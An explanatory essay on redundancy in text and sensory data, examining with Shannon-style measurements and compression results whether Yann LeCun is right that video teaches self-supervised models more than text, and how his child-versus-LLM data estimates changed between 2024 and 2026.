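# Redundancy in Text and Sensory Data, and What Self-Supervised Learning Extracts from It

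## What is redundancy, and why would a self-supervised learner need it?

Self-supervised learning trains a model on targets that come from the data itself, without labels from people. A language model receives a stretch of text and predicts what follows. An image model receives a photograph with some patches missing and fills them in. This works only if some parts of the data carry information about other parts. Information theory, the mathematical treatment of messages that Claude Shannon set out in the 1940s, measures this predictability as redundancy.

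Text and sensory data (recordings of the physical world, such as images, video and sound) differ in redundancy, and researchers disagree about which teaches a model more. In March 2024, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that models trained by prediction learn more from sensory data because it is more redundant. Whether that conclusion follows depends on exactly what redundancy measures.

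### Entropy, redundancy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X is the average number of bits it takes to name its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the value x, and the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely values has 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits. For a given number of values, entropy is highest when all are equally likely. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

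A text or a video is a sequence, and its symbols depend on one another. The entropy rate h is the average number of bits per symbol that stay unpredictable when everything before the symbol is known:

h = lim H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁), as n grows without limit

Redundancy compares this rate with the most the same set of symbols could carry:

R = 1 − h / H_max

Redundancy is the share of a signal's maximum capacity taken up by content that is predictable from the rest of the signal. If redundancy is 75%, a quarter of the capacity carries new information.

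Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The quantity is symmetrical, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. It connects to redundancy through a simple split. The gap between maximum entropy and entropy rate has two sources:

H_max − h = [H_max − H(X)] + [H(X) − h]

The first bracket comes from unequal frequencies, such as the abundance of the letter e in English. The second is the mutual information between a symbol and everything before it. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, the physiologist Horace Barlow (2001) made a similar distinction. He called redundancy manifest when single elements differ in frequency, which anyone can discover by counting, and hidden when it lies in combinations of elements. Hidden redundancy can be very hard to find. Barlow pointed out that one would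 have to measure the frequency of every possible message to be sure of having found all of it.

Some authors use the word only for the hidden part, the dependence between variables. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) defines redundancy as the distance between the joint distribution of a set of variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. For two variables and the most common measure of distance, this is their mutual information. A biased coin has no redundancy under this definition but does under Shannon's. A claim that one kind of data is "more redundant" than another therefore needs a definition, which people seldom give in conversation.

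### Four sequences of two symbols

Sequences made of only two symbols, A and B, have a maximum entropy of 1 bit per symbol, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Sequence | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Redundancy | Mutual information between neighbours (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| The same symbol for ever | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Biased coin, A nine times in ten | 0.469 | 53% | 0 |
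| Chain that repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9 | 0.469 | 53% | 0.531 |

A sequence of fair coin flips has no redundancy, so a learner can't predict any flip better than chance. A constant sequence is fully redundant and trivial to predict. One symbol reveals all the others, which leaves no uncertainty for neighbouring symbols to reduce.

The chain is the interesting row. After an A, the next symbol is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the same holds the other way round after a B. The uncertainty at each step is that of a 90/10 choice:

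h = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

Over half of the chain's capacity is redundant. A and B are equally frequent in the long run, so all of the redundancy is in the relation between neighbouring symbols, and symbol counts alone don't reveal it. The dependence between symbols weakens with distance. Symbols two steps apart agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits, while symbols ten steps apart share less than a hundredth of a bit. A single number, 0.9, describes the chain's entire structure. Once a model has estimated it, another billion symbols will only make the estimate more precise.

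Two sources can be equally redundant but differ in how much a learner has to acquire to predict them. For example, two sources might both produce blocks of twenty symbols, with the first ten symbols of each block decided by fair coin tosses. In one source, the last ten symbols copy the first ten. In the other, they come from a fixed table that assigns ten random symbols to each of the 1,024 possible openings. Averaged over a block, both sources have an entropy rate of 0.5 bits per symbol and a redundancy of 50%. The learner needs only one rule for the copying source, but for the other it has to learn the table's 10,240 bits entry by entry.

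So the table source is a little less redundant than the chain, but it has thousands of bits to learn, while the chain has only one parameter. Redundancy is necessary for learning by prediction, but it does not measure how much there is to learn. Epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, is a recent attempt to measure that.

### How the training objectives use it

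Next-token prediction trains a model to give a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens before it. The penalty at each step is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came. On the two-symbol chain, a model that gives both symbols equal probability has a penalty of 1 bit every time. A model that has learned the 0.9 probability has an average penalty of 0.469 bits, which is the chain's entropy rate, and no model can do better in the long run. Learning can therefore reduce the average penalty by at most 0.531 bits per symbol compared with blind guessing, which is the redundancy multiplied by the capacity. If the redundancy were zero, no model could do better than blind guessing in the long run, so there would be nothing to learn.

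Masked prediction hides part of an input and trains a model to restore it from what remains on both sides. LeCun describes next-word prediction as the special case in which the network can look only to the left. The two objectives can draw different amounts of help from the same redundancy, as the chain shows. A hidden symbol has two visible neighbours, which agree 82% of the time. When they agree, the hidden symbol matches them with a probability of almost 99%, and in the remaining 18% of cases it is a coin toss. On average, 0.258 bits remain unpredictable, compared with 0.469 for a model that sees only the past. The lower figure does not mean that the chain is more compressible, because masked prediction uses each link between neighbours twice, once to predict the symbol at each end.

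Unlike both of these objectives, a joint-embedding method does not restore the data. It takes two versions of one input, such as a photograph and a cropped and blurred copy, and runs each through an encoder to produce a representation, the pattern of internal activations that a model computes from an input. It trains the encoders until the two representations agree. Information found in only one version does not help them agree, and the encoders cannot create more dependence between the versions. Bi and colleagues show, for their whole family of redundancy measures, that processing the parts of a signal separately never increases the dependence between them. An encoder can also achieve perfect agreement by ignoring its input and always producing the same output, a degenerate solution that researchers call collapse. Like the constant sequence, this output has no content.

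In latent prediction, a closely related method, the model predicts the representation of a missing part instead of its pixels or words. LeCun's own proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), works this way.

Researchers find out what a representation contains by training a probe, a small model that predicts a given property from another model's representations. LeCun gives an example from V-JEPA, a version of his architecture for video. In training, V-JEPA predicts the representation of a full clip from a version with the same region hidden in each of about 16 frames. LeCun says a classifier trained on the resulting representations could then identify the action in a video with "pretty good accuracy". V-JEPA's own training used no action labels, so the information that distinguishes actions had to come from what the parts of the videos share.

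### Attneave and Barlow on the senses

The idea that a learner relies on redundancy is much older than these methods. The psychologist Fred Attneave applied Shannon's ideas to vision within a few years of their publication. In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (1954), he divided a simple picture, a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk against a white wall, into 4,000 cells. He had six subjects guess the colour of each cell, row by row, until they were right. They made between 13 and 26 errors each, whereas random guessing would produce about 4,000. Attneave estimated from their guesses that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits, out of a possible 6,340, which makes it 97.5 to 99.5% redundant. However, the picture had only three flat colours, and Attneave himself said the technique suited only simple and somewhat contrived situations.

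People made most of their errors at the edges of objects, especially at corners, where an edge changes direction, and very few inside a patch of even colour. Once they noticed that the bottle was symmetrical, they made almost no errors on its right side. Four of the six assumed in the first row that the desk would sit symmetrically in the picture, and guessed wrong as a result. Attneave concluded that any physical regularity is a source of redundancy for an organism that can detect it, and that a major task of perception is to remove some of that redundancy and describe the scene more concisely.

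Attneave also considered a pattern with no redundancy. He had assistants fill in a grid of 19,600 cells, black or white, from a table of random numbers. The result looks like an even grey texture. Attneave proposed that viewers average out what they cannot predict and keep a few statistics, such as the size of the cells and the proportion of black. If the pattern were used as upholstery, any other random grid would satisfy the viewer, even though replacing the original would lose all 19,600 bits.

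In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the sensory system recodes its redundant input to carry the same information with fewer nerve impulses. Physiologists knew the anatomy of the senses but not its purpose, and he compared them to someone trying to understand a wing without knowing that birds fly.

Forty years later, in a 2001 paper, Barlow judged that he and Attneave had overemphasized compression. The two optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex alone has perhaps a billion neurons, so the capacity of the representation seems to increase from eye to cortex. A tightly compressed code would also serve a brain badly, because most neurons would respond to many different things, making it hard to count how often any one thing occurs. Barlow still regarded redundancy as an animal's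 main source of knowledge about its surroundings, apart from what its genes supply, and he thought good coding should make hidden redundancy manifest instead of removing it.

For example, we can recode the two-symbol chain by recording whether each symbol repeats the one before it. The result behaves like flips of a biased coin that lands on "same" nine times in ten, which is the third row of the table. The recoding loses no information, because we can restore the chain from the first symbol and these records, and the redundancy is still 53%. But the regularity that lay in pairs of symbols now appears in the counts of single symbols. This is a small example of what people hope a learned representation will do.

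### LeCun's claim and Fridman's objection

LeCun applies the idea to machines. He told Fridman at 00:32:57 that systems that learn by prediction "learn more concept if the input data you feed them is more redundant". More redundancy lets them capture more of the data's internal structure. He argued that sensory input such as vision is far more redundant than text, so self-supervision will not work as well on text. He had already written in a late-2023 LinkedIn post that there is more to learn from video than from text because video is more redundant, as Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* reported.

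Fridman had suggested the opposite earlier in the interview, at 00:05:57. He argued that language is already highly compressed and that people have put what they know into it, so a byte of text holds more knowledge than a byte of video, and text alone might hold enough for a model of the physical world. LeCun agreed that language may well carry more information because it is compressed, but said that compression also makes it less redundant.

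An extreme case supports LeCun here. An ideal compression program would turn an encyclopaedia into a string of bits that looks like coin tosses. The string would hold all the same knowledge in as few bits as possible, but a model predicting the next bit would never do better than chance. Maximizing knowledge per byte therefore removes the patterns a model needs to learn by prediction.

Calling language compressed does not show that it is less redundant than vision. Barlow warned against confusing reversible codes, which remove redundancy, with selective codes, which discard information for good. A sentence about a room is selective, since it mentions the couch but omits the weave of the carpet. LeCun makes the same point a minute or two before his claim about redundancy, when he says that language has already eliminated much of the information that is not predictable. If so, this selection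 should make language more redundant, because removing the unpredictable part of a signal raises the predictable share of what remains. Text may still be less redundant than vision, since writers also leave out much that readers can fill in, but only measurement can settle the question.

Redundancy is also a proportion, so it doesn't show how many unpredictable bits a signal contains. A video frame with a capacity of eight million bits that is 99% redundant would still contain 80,000 unpredictable bits, far more than a paragraph of text could hold. A signal can therefore be more redundant than text and still leave a predictor with much more noise.

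Video is more redundant than text, but by LeCun's account it has been harder to learn from. Experience so far therefore does not favour the simple reading of the claim, that more redundancy improves learning whatever the training objective. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation printed in *Daedalus*, LeCun recalls working on video prediction for at least ten years, hoping that a system trained on it would come to understand how the world works. He was surprised when a simple form of prediction succeeded on text instead. He attributes the difficulty with video to the training objective rather than the data. A model can give a probability to every word in a vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame.

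That is also his recent emphasis. According to the description of The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode with LeCun from 15 December, his new company is building models that predict in an abstract representation space. In the *Daedalus* conversation, he bases his whole argument on what cannot be predicted and leaves out redundancy. This is hardly a retraction, but it makes the March 2024 interview the clearest statement of the claim to test.

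### What counts as an abstraction

LeCun did not define "concept," and the claim cannot be tested without a definition that an experiment could check. For this purpose, an abstraction is an internal variable that represents something not written in the input, stays the same across surface forms, and affects the model's output.

A model can predict the plain chain from the last symbol, which is in the input, so it doesn't need an internal variable. Suppose instead that the source switches, at long and irregular intervals, between a sticky mode that repeats the last symbol with probability 0.9 and a restless mode that repeats it with probability 0.1. No symbol marks the mode, so a good predictor has to infer it from the recent pattern and has reason to form an internal variable for it. That variable should have the same value for AAAAA as for BBBBB, since both point to the sticky mode, and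 a different value for ABABA. Changing the variable while keeping the last symbol the same should reverse the prediction.

LeCun uses "abstract" more loosely, for a representation that drops the details nobody can predict and keeps what makes prediction possible. His example in LeCun and Manyika is the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature and leaves out the position and speed of every molecule. Most abstractions in the stricter sense would also fit this definition, but a representation can fit it and still track only the surface of the input, or track something the model doesn't use. He comes closer to the strict sense when he tells Fridman that he thinks about a mathematical concept in pretty much the same way whether he is going to express it in French or in English.

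The last part of the definition is the hardest to establish. A probe that reads the mode from a model's activations proves that the information is there, but the model's predictions may not depend on it. To test whether they do, a researcher has to set the variable to its other value inside the model and see whether the predictions change.

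## How redundant are text, images, sound and video?

LeCun's claim depends on sensory data being more redundant than text. Researchers have measured the redundancy of both, though seldom by the same method. In most of the measurements, a person or a program predicts the data, and the number of bits needed to correct the predictions is an upper bound on the entropy. A better predictor might reduce that number, so the redundancy calculated from it is a lower bound.

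### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon first measured the redundancy of English by counting letters and short sequences of letters. With 26 letters and a space, each symbol can carry at most log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits. Letter frequencies reduce the uncertainty to 4.03 bits, knowing the previous letter reduces it to 3.32, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.1. Counting soon becomes impractical for longer sequences, since there are about 200 trillion possible blocks of ten symbols. So Shannon turned to people, who already know a great deal about what tends to follow what in English.

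A subject reads the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next symbol, trying again until the guess is right. The experimenter records the number of guesses, and the subject moves on to the next symbol with all the preceding text visible. In one run of 102 symbols, the subject needed one guess for 79 symbols, two for eight, and more than five for eight.

The list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage. Shannon explained this with an imaginary identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the counts, the twin could recover each letter by making that number of guesses. But the counts are much easier to analyse than the letters, because most of the counts are 1. In Barlow's terms, the game turns hidden redundancy into manifest redundancy.

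Let qᵢ be the share of symbols that take i guesses. Shannon proved that, for an ideal guesser, the entropy F lies between two sums:

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

For example, suppose a subject guesses 80% of the symbols on the first try and the other 20% on the second. Every position might be an 80/20 choice, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. Or 60% of the positions might be certain and 40% might be coin tosses, which would give the same score but an average entropy of only 0.4 bits. Because the guess counts fit both cases, they only narrow the entropy to a range.

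For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 random passages of fifteen symbols from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the subject consult frequency tables and a dictionary. With no context, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. The subject's first guess was right 60% of the time with 14 preceding letters, and 80% of the time in a further test with about 100. The scores from that test put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, which is a redundancy of 73 to 87% relative to the capacity of 4.75 bits. Shannon summarized the entropy as about one bit per letter and the redundancy as roughly 75%.

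That range comes from only 100 guessed letters, and Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error. People are also not ideal guessers, but rough calculations persuaded him that the lower bound still held. He found newspapers, scientific work and poetry generally somewhat harder to guess than ordinary literary English.

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets. The subject spreads some capital over the 27 possible symbols, and the stake on the right one pays 27 for 1. If the subject starts with one unit and has Sₙ units after n symbols, the estimate is

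H = (1 − (1/n) log₂₇ Sₙ) log₂ 27

A subject who knows nothing spreads the capital evenly, ends with what they started with, and gets an estimate of 4.75 bits. A subject who always stakes everything on the right symbol gets an estimate of zero. Because bets record how sure the subject is, this method can reach a single value, while Shannon's guess counts give a range. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, simulated the guessing game with models of known entropy to see where in that range the true value tends to fall. He estimated the entropy of English at 1.1 bits per character or less.

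### Language models as subjects

A language model suits the betting game because its probabilities can serve as the bets. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models with between one and eight billion parameters on web pages, encyclopaedia articles, news, stories and poems. They averaged the penalty −log₂ p over the real text and converted it from bits per token to bits per character, at four to five characters per token.

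With 100 characters of context, the models' results fall within Shannon's range. Shannon thought the uncertainty levelled off at around that length. But Scheibner and colleagues found that on web pages it keeps falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context they tested. About half of the fall occurs because the model can predict more tokens almost with certainty as it reads more context. Poems need more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia, and their uncertainty does seem to level off. This could be a property of poetry or a result of how much poetry was in the models' training data.

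*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that it is still an open question whether the entropy rate of English is above zero. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed Shannon's data and proposed that the uncertainty about the next letter falls as one over the square root of the context length. If that continued indefinitely, the entropy rate would be zero and English would be 100% redundant, but no measurement over a finite context can show whether it does. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) says that current opinion considers Hilberg's proposal too strong and favours a relaxed version with a positive entropy rate.

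Scheibner and colleagues do give a rough upper limit. The long decline may come from a hidden variable, such as the topic, that the model estimates better with more text. If so, they argue, the uncertainty that remains once the topic is fixed must be less than half a bit per character. Their 93-character alphabet has a capacity of 6.5 bits per character, so the redundancy would be over 92%. Such percentages depend a good deal on the alphabet. One bit per character is a redundancy of 79% against Shannon's 27 symbols, but 87.5% against the eight bits of a computer byte.

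### Pixels and their neighbours

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, because most of them show the same surface under the same light. If two brightness values follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, they share −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of information. A correlation of 0.95 would give 1.7 bits, so knowing one pixel would save 1.7 of the eight bits it takes to store the next.

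Field (1987) argued that natural scenes have consistent statistical properties, although many researchers had thought them too varied for any general description. One such property is the shape of the power spectrum, which is the strength of each wave when an image is described as a sum of waves, from broad shading to fine texture. In natural images, power falls roughly as one over the square of the spatial frequency, so waves that are twice as fine have about a quarter of the power. Random noise, by contrast, has equal power at every frequency. The spectrum is mathematically equivalent to the correlations between pairs of pixels at every distance, so it omits any pattern that appears only in three or more pixels together.

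Petrov and Zhaoping (2003), in *Local correlations, information redundancy, and the sufficient pixel depth in natural images*, calculated that patterns of three pixels increase the redundancy by only 4%. They also found that the information pixels share stops growing at a precision of about six bits per pixel. Neighbouring pixels are therefore almost no help in predicting the two finest bits of an ordinary eight-bit pixel.

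Daniel Kersten adapted Shannon's game to pictures in *Predictability and redundancy of natural images* (1987). He had observers restore missing pixels by guessing, using pictures of 128 by 128 pixels with 16 grey levels. Redundancy across eight pictures ranged from 46%, for complicated foliage, to 74%, for a face. A pixel with 16 possible levels can carry four bits, so about 2.2 bits per pixel were unpredictable in the foliage and about one in the face. Attneave's much simpler ink bottle was over 97% redundant.

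Guessing games with people are too slow to cover long contexts. In *Lower bounds on the redundancy of natural images*, Hosseini, Sinz and Bethge instead measured the mutual information between a pixel and a growing neighbourhood of pixels that come before it in a fixed order. This neighbourhood corresponds to Shannon's growing context of preceding letters. Mutual information measures only the dependence between pixels, so it leaves out redundancy that comes from some brightness values being more common than others.

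### One compressor for text, images and speech

Text and images are easier to compare when the same program compresses both. An arithmetic coder can turn any predictor into a lossless compressor, one that restores the data exactly. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities of the next symbol. It keeps the part for the symbol that actually comes, divides that part again for the following symbol, and so on. A well-predicted symbol leaves a wide interval, which takes few bits to specify. The final code is a bit or two longer than the sum of the penalties −log₂ p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to each symbol that came.

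Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* with Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model trained on text. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, photographs and recorded speech, and fed them to the model in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Each piece of a photograph was a grey patch of 32 by 64 pixels. In the results table, Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, the image patches to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0%. The abstract gives lower figures for images and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%, and the main text doesn't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, Chinchilla did better than the specialized formats, PNG for images (58.5%) and FLAC for sound (30.3%).

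On these figures, Wikipedia is 92% redundant, speech 79% and image patches 52%, the reverse of the order LeCun's claim implies. But the comparison favours text, because a compressor can use only the redundancy its predictor detects, and Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and, as far as anyone knows, no images or sound. The patches also lacked colour and surroundings, which would have helped with prediction. In the same study, a much smaller model with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia to 17% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the image patches.

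The percentages also exclude the model's size. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla is about 140 times as large as each of the files. Programs that learn while they compress avoid both problems, since they start untrained and the decoder can repeat the learning. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), NNCP, a neural network of this kind, is among the leaders on a standard benchmark for compressing Wikipedia.

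Later work has improved on these results for every kind of data. *Lossless data compression by large models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) reports about twice the compression ratio of JPEG-XL for images, FLAC for sound and lossless H.264 for video, and four times that of bz2 for text. The older formats left so much redundancy in all four that today's best estimates of redundancy may also be too low.

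The choice of recordings can matter as much as the choice of compressor. FLAC predicts each sound sample from the few before it and stores the errors. It compressed the speech in Delétang and colleagues' study to about 30% of its size, but the audio in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) only to 54%. Small transformers in the later study reached 49%. Estimates of the redundancy of sound based on FLAC alone therefore range from 46% to about 70%, depending on the recordings.

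### Why video's ratio is in a class of its own

A frame of 1080p video has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with three bytes of colour each. At 24 frames a second, raw video therefore takes up

1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 24 ≈ 149 million bytes per second

A typical internet video stream carries five megabits, or 0.625 million bytes, per second. The uncompressed video is about 240 times larger, as though 99.6% of it were redundant.

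Much of the saving comes from redundancy. A video codec, the program that compresses and restores a stream, predicts each block of pixels from a similar block in a nearby frame and stores the difference. But it rounds the difference first, which permanently destroys information, so in Barlow's terms the code is partly selective. The ratio also depends on the bit rate the publisher chooses, and so on how much detail viewers are willing to lose. At half the rate, the same film would have a ratio of 480 to 1, although its entropy would be unchanged.

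A text compressor that was also allowed to discard detail could return a summary. A one-page synopsis of a 300-page novel has a ratio of 300 to 1, but that doesn't make the novel 99.7% redundant. Shannon's figures and Chinchilla's 8.3% are for exact recovery, so a fair comparison would hold video to the same standard. Estimates for still images have the same problem. Ruderman (1994) took the tenfold saving of practical image coding as a sign of how redundant images are, but one of the two methods he mentioned was JPEG, which normally discards detail.

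Exact recovery is expensive for anything that comes from a camera, because the sensor adds random noise to every pixel. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 256. Its entropy is then

½ log₂(2πe) ≈ 2.05 bits per sample

No predictor can remove this noise, even when the scene is still. Eight-bit video with that much noise has a redundancy of at most 74%, so no lossless codec could compress it to much less than a quarter of its size. This limit doesn't apply to clean animation. Researchers can also avoid the noise by changing what they compress. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* describes a contest for driving video in which a neural network first reduces the frames to tokens, which loses detail, and the entries then compress the tokens without loss.

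By Shannon's measure, ordinary camera footage may well be less redundant than English. LeCun's claim is much more plausible for the part of a video that viewers care about, but that is a different quantity, which depends on what people choose to ignore.

### How far apart the shared information lies

In images, most of the redundancy is between close neighbours. Kersten found that when a picture was nearly complete, a simple program using only the nearest pixels predicted a missing pixel as well as his observers did. Distant pixels are correlated too, as the power spectrum shows, but they add little once the adjacent pixels are known. In video, the closest neighbours include the same spot in the frames just before and after. Long-range structure in images, such as the symmetry of Attneave's bottle, accounts for few of the bits. A model can therefore fill in a small hidden patch largely by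 continuing what surrounds it, which affects how much of an image to hide in training.

Neighbouring characters in text also depend strongly on each other. This dependence fades over five to ten characters, but a weak dependence remains at longer distances and hardly fades at all. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, contrasted this with Markov processes, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They proved that in an ordinary Markov process, the mutual information between two symbols eventually falls by a constant factor with each step of distance between them. For the two-symbol chain the factor is 0.64, so ten more steps remove almost 99% of the mutual information. In English and French text, they found that mutual information falls far more slowly, roughly as a power of the distance.

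They showed that grammar could produce this pattern. Suppose a text grows like a tree, with each symbol branching into several new ones. If each symbol branches into two, symbols 1,000 places apart in the text are only about 20 steps apart along the branches. Information fades with each step, and the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the distance, so the result is a power law. However, most of the long-range information in their Wikipedia sample seemed to come from formatting code, and in their French sample from poems.

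Scheibner and colleagues repeated the measurement on a much larger collection of web pages, counting about a billion pairs of characters at each distance. At long range, the mutual information falls as the distance to the power −0.12, so characters ten times as far apart share only 24% less information. The amounts are tiny, and in Wikipedia they are even smaller and seem to fall faster beyond 1,000 characters.

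The mutual information between two single symbols can also mislead. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sequence that repeats one random symbol forever. Any two symbols share all their information, however far apart, yet there is only one symbol to remember. The paper proposes measuring the mutual information between the two halves of a text instead. In the repeating sequence, this measure is the same at any length. It also stays at 0.531 bits in the two-symbol chain, because only the last symbol of the first half helps to predict the second half.

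In text it grows. The relaxed form of Hilberg's law says that a block of n symbols has an entropy of roughly

H(n) ≈ hn + A nᵝ, with β between 0 and 1

Here h is the entropy rate and A is a constant. Two adjacent blocks of length n share 2H(n) − H(2n) bits. The h terms cancel, leaving (2 − 2ᵝ) A nᵝ. With β = 0.5, doubling the block length multiplies the shared information by 1.41.

Researchers disagree about β. Hilberg's value of 0.5 rested on blocks of up to 100 characters, which *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) calls meagre evidence. Chen and colleagues cite later estimates of 0.82 and 0.95 but doubt the methods behind both. They found power-law growth over thousands of tokens when they used a language model with 405 billion parameters on old books and Wikipedia. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural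 Language* disputes the power law, reporting results that fit slower growth, as a power of the logarithm of the length.

The growth affects how well models predict long texts, which supports the measurement. A model that reads from left to right has to store whatever the first half of a text shares with the second, so its memory must grow at least as fast as the shared information. A transformer's memory grows fast enough because it keeps an entry for every earlier token. Mamba, a rival design, stores the past in a state of fixed size. Chen and colleagues trained small models of both types on 4,096-token passages from books. A transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million predicted the early tokens about equally well, but the transformer predicted the later ones better.

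Even if each pixel depended only on its neighbours, the two halves of a larger image would share more information, because the border between them would be longer. Growth alone therefore does not distinguish text from images. Reading order can also put related pixels far apart. For a model that reads 1080p video pixel by pixel, the pixel directly above is 1,920 places back, and the same spot in the previous frame is over two million places back. These distances are fixed, so a model can be built to use those positions, whereas in text the helpful word may be anywhere in the preceding pages and the model has to find it.

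The table lists the main figures. For the lossless compression results, redundancy is one minus the ratio of compressed size to original size, where compressed size excludes the model.

| Modality | Measure | Value | Lossy or lossless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text, 27 symbols | Human guessing, about 100 letters of context (Shannon) | 0.6–1.3 bits per letter; 73–87% redundant | Lossless |
| English text, 27 symbols | Simulated guessing game (Mahoney) | At most 1.1 bits per character; at least 77% redundant | Lossless |
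| Wikipedia text | Compression by Chinchilla 70B (Delétang and colleagues) | 8.3% of original size; 92% redundant | Lossless |
| Photographs, 16 grey levels | Human guessing (Kersten) | 46–74% redundant | Lossless |
| Photographs, grey patches | Compression by Chinchilla 70B (Delétang and colleagues) | 48.0% of original size; 52% redundant | Lossless |
| Recorded speech | Compression by Chinchilla 70B (Delétang and colleagues) | 21.0% of original size; 79% redundant | Lossless |
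| Audio | Small pre-trained transformer (*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*) | 49% of original size; 51% redundant | Lossless |
| 1080p video, 24 frames a second | Raw size against a stream of 5 Mbit/s | About 240 to 1; no redundancy figure follows | Lossy |

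## Does a child see more data than a language model reads?

LeCun also argues that a young child has already taken in more data by sight than a language model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. He has presented this calculation publicly at least twice, with different numbers.

In his March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he put a model's training text at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes (a terabyte, TB, is 10¹² bytes). A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. He compared this with a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours, receiving about 20 megabytes per second through the optic nerve, the bundle of fibres that connects the eye to the brain:

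16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

In the newer version, LeCun counts 20 to 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, and only 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerve. These figures come from an interview clip described in a Chinese news report of 30 November, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

| | March 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 trillion | 20–30 trillion |
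| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text | 20 TB | 60–90 TB |
| Optic nerve | 20 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
| Child's visual input | 1,150 TB | 115 TB |
| Ratio of child to text | 58 to 1 | 1.3–1.9 to 1 |

By LeCun's own rounded figures, the ratio of the child's data to the model's fell from about fifty to about one. Most of the drop comes from the optic nerve, whose data rate he cut to a tenth. The amount of text grew by a factor of three to four and a half, partly because he counted three bytes per token instead of two. Two bytes can distinguish 65,536 tokens and three can distinguish almost 17 million, so a model with a large vocabulary needs the third byte, but it makes the total 50% larger for the same text.

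In 2024 LeCun concluded that people see far more information than they get through language, and that most of their knowledge therefore comes from observing and interacting with the world. He doubted that predicting words could build a model of the world, because "there's just not enough information there". In the 2026 clip he concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, and that systems have to understand the real world. The 2024 argument depends on the child receiving far more data than the language model. With the two amounts about equal, the 2026 argument depends on sensory data teaching a child something that the same number of bytes of text does not. In July 2026 LeCun was still making the stronger claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*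 (2026).

### What the optic nerve carries

Physiologists' estimates lie close to both of LeCun's rates. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) showed short movies of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the electrical pulses, or spikes, of ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. They played each movie 60 to 100 times to measure the noise, which is the variation in a cell's response from one showing to the next. They then subtracted the entropy of the noise from the total entropy of the spikes to get the information about the movie, which averaged 6 to 13 bits per second per cell, depending on the type of cell.

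The guinea pig's 100,000 or so ganglion cells would together send about 875,000 bits per second. A human eye has about ten times as many cells, so it would send roughly 1.1 megabytes per second, or 2.2 for both eyes, which is close to LeCun's 2026 figure. This estimate is probably too high, because Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel. Neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene, and a person's two eyes see much the same thing, so adding up the cells' rates counts some information more than once.

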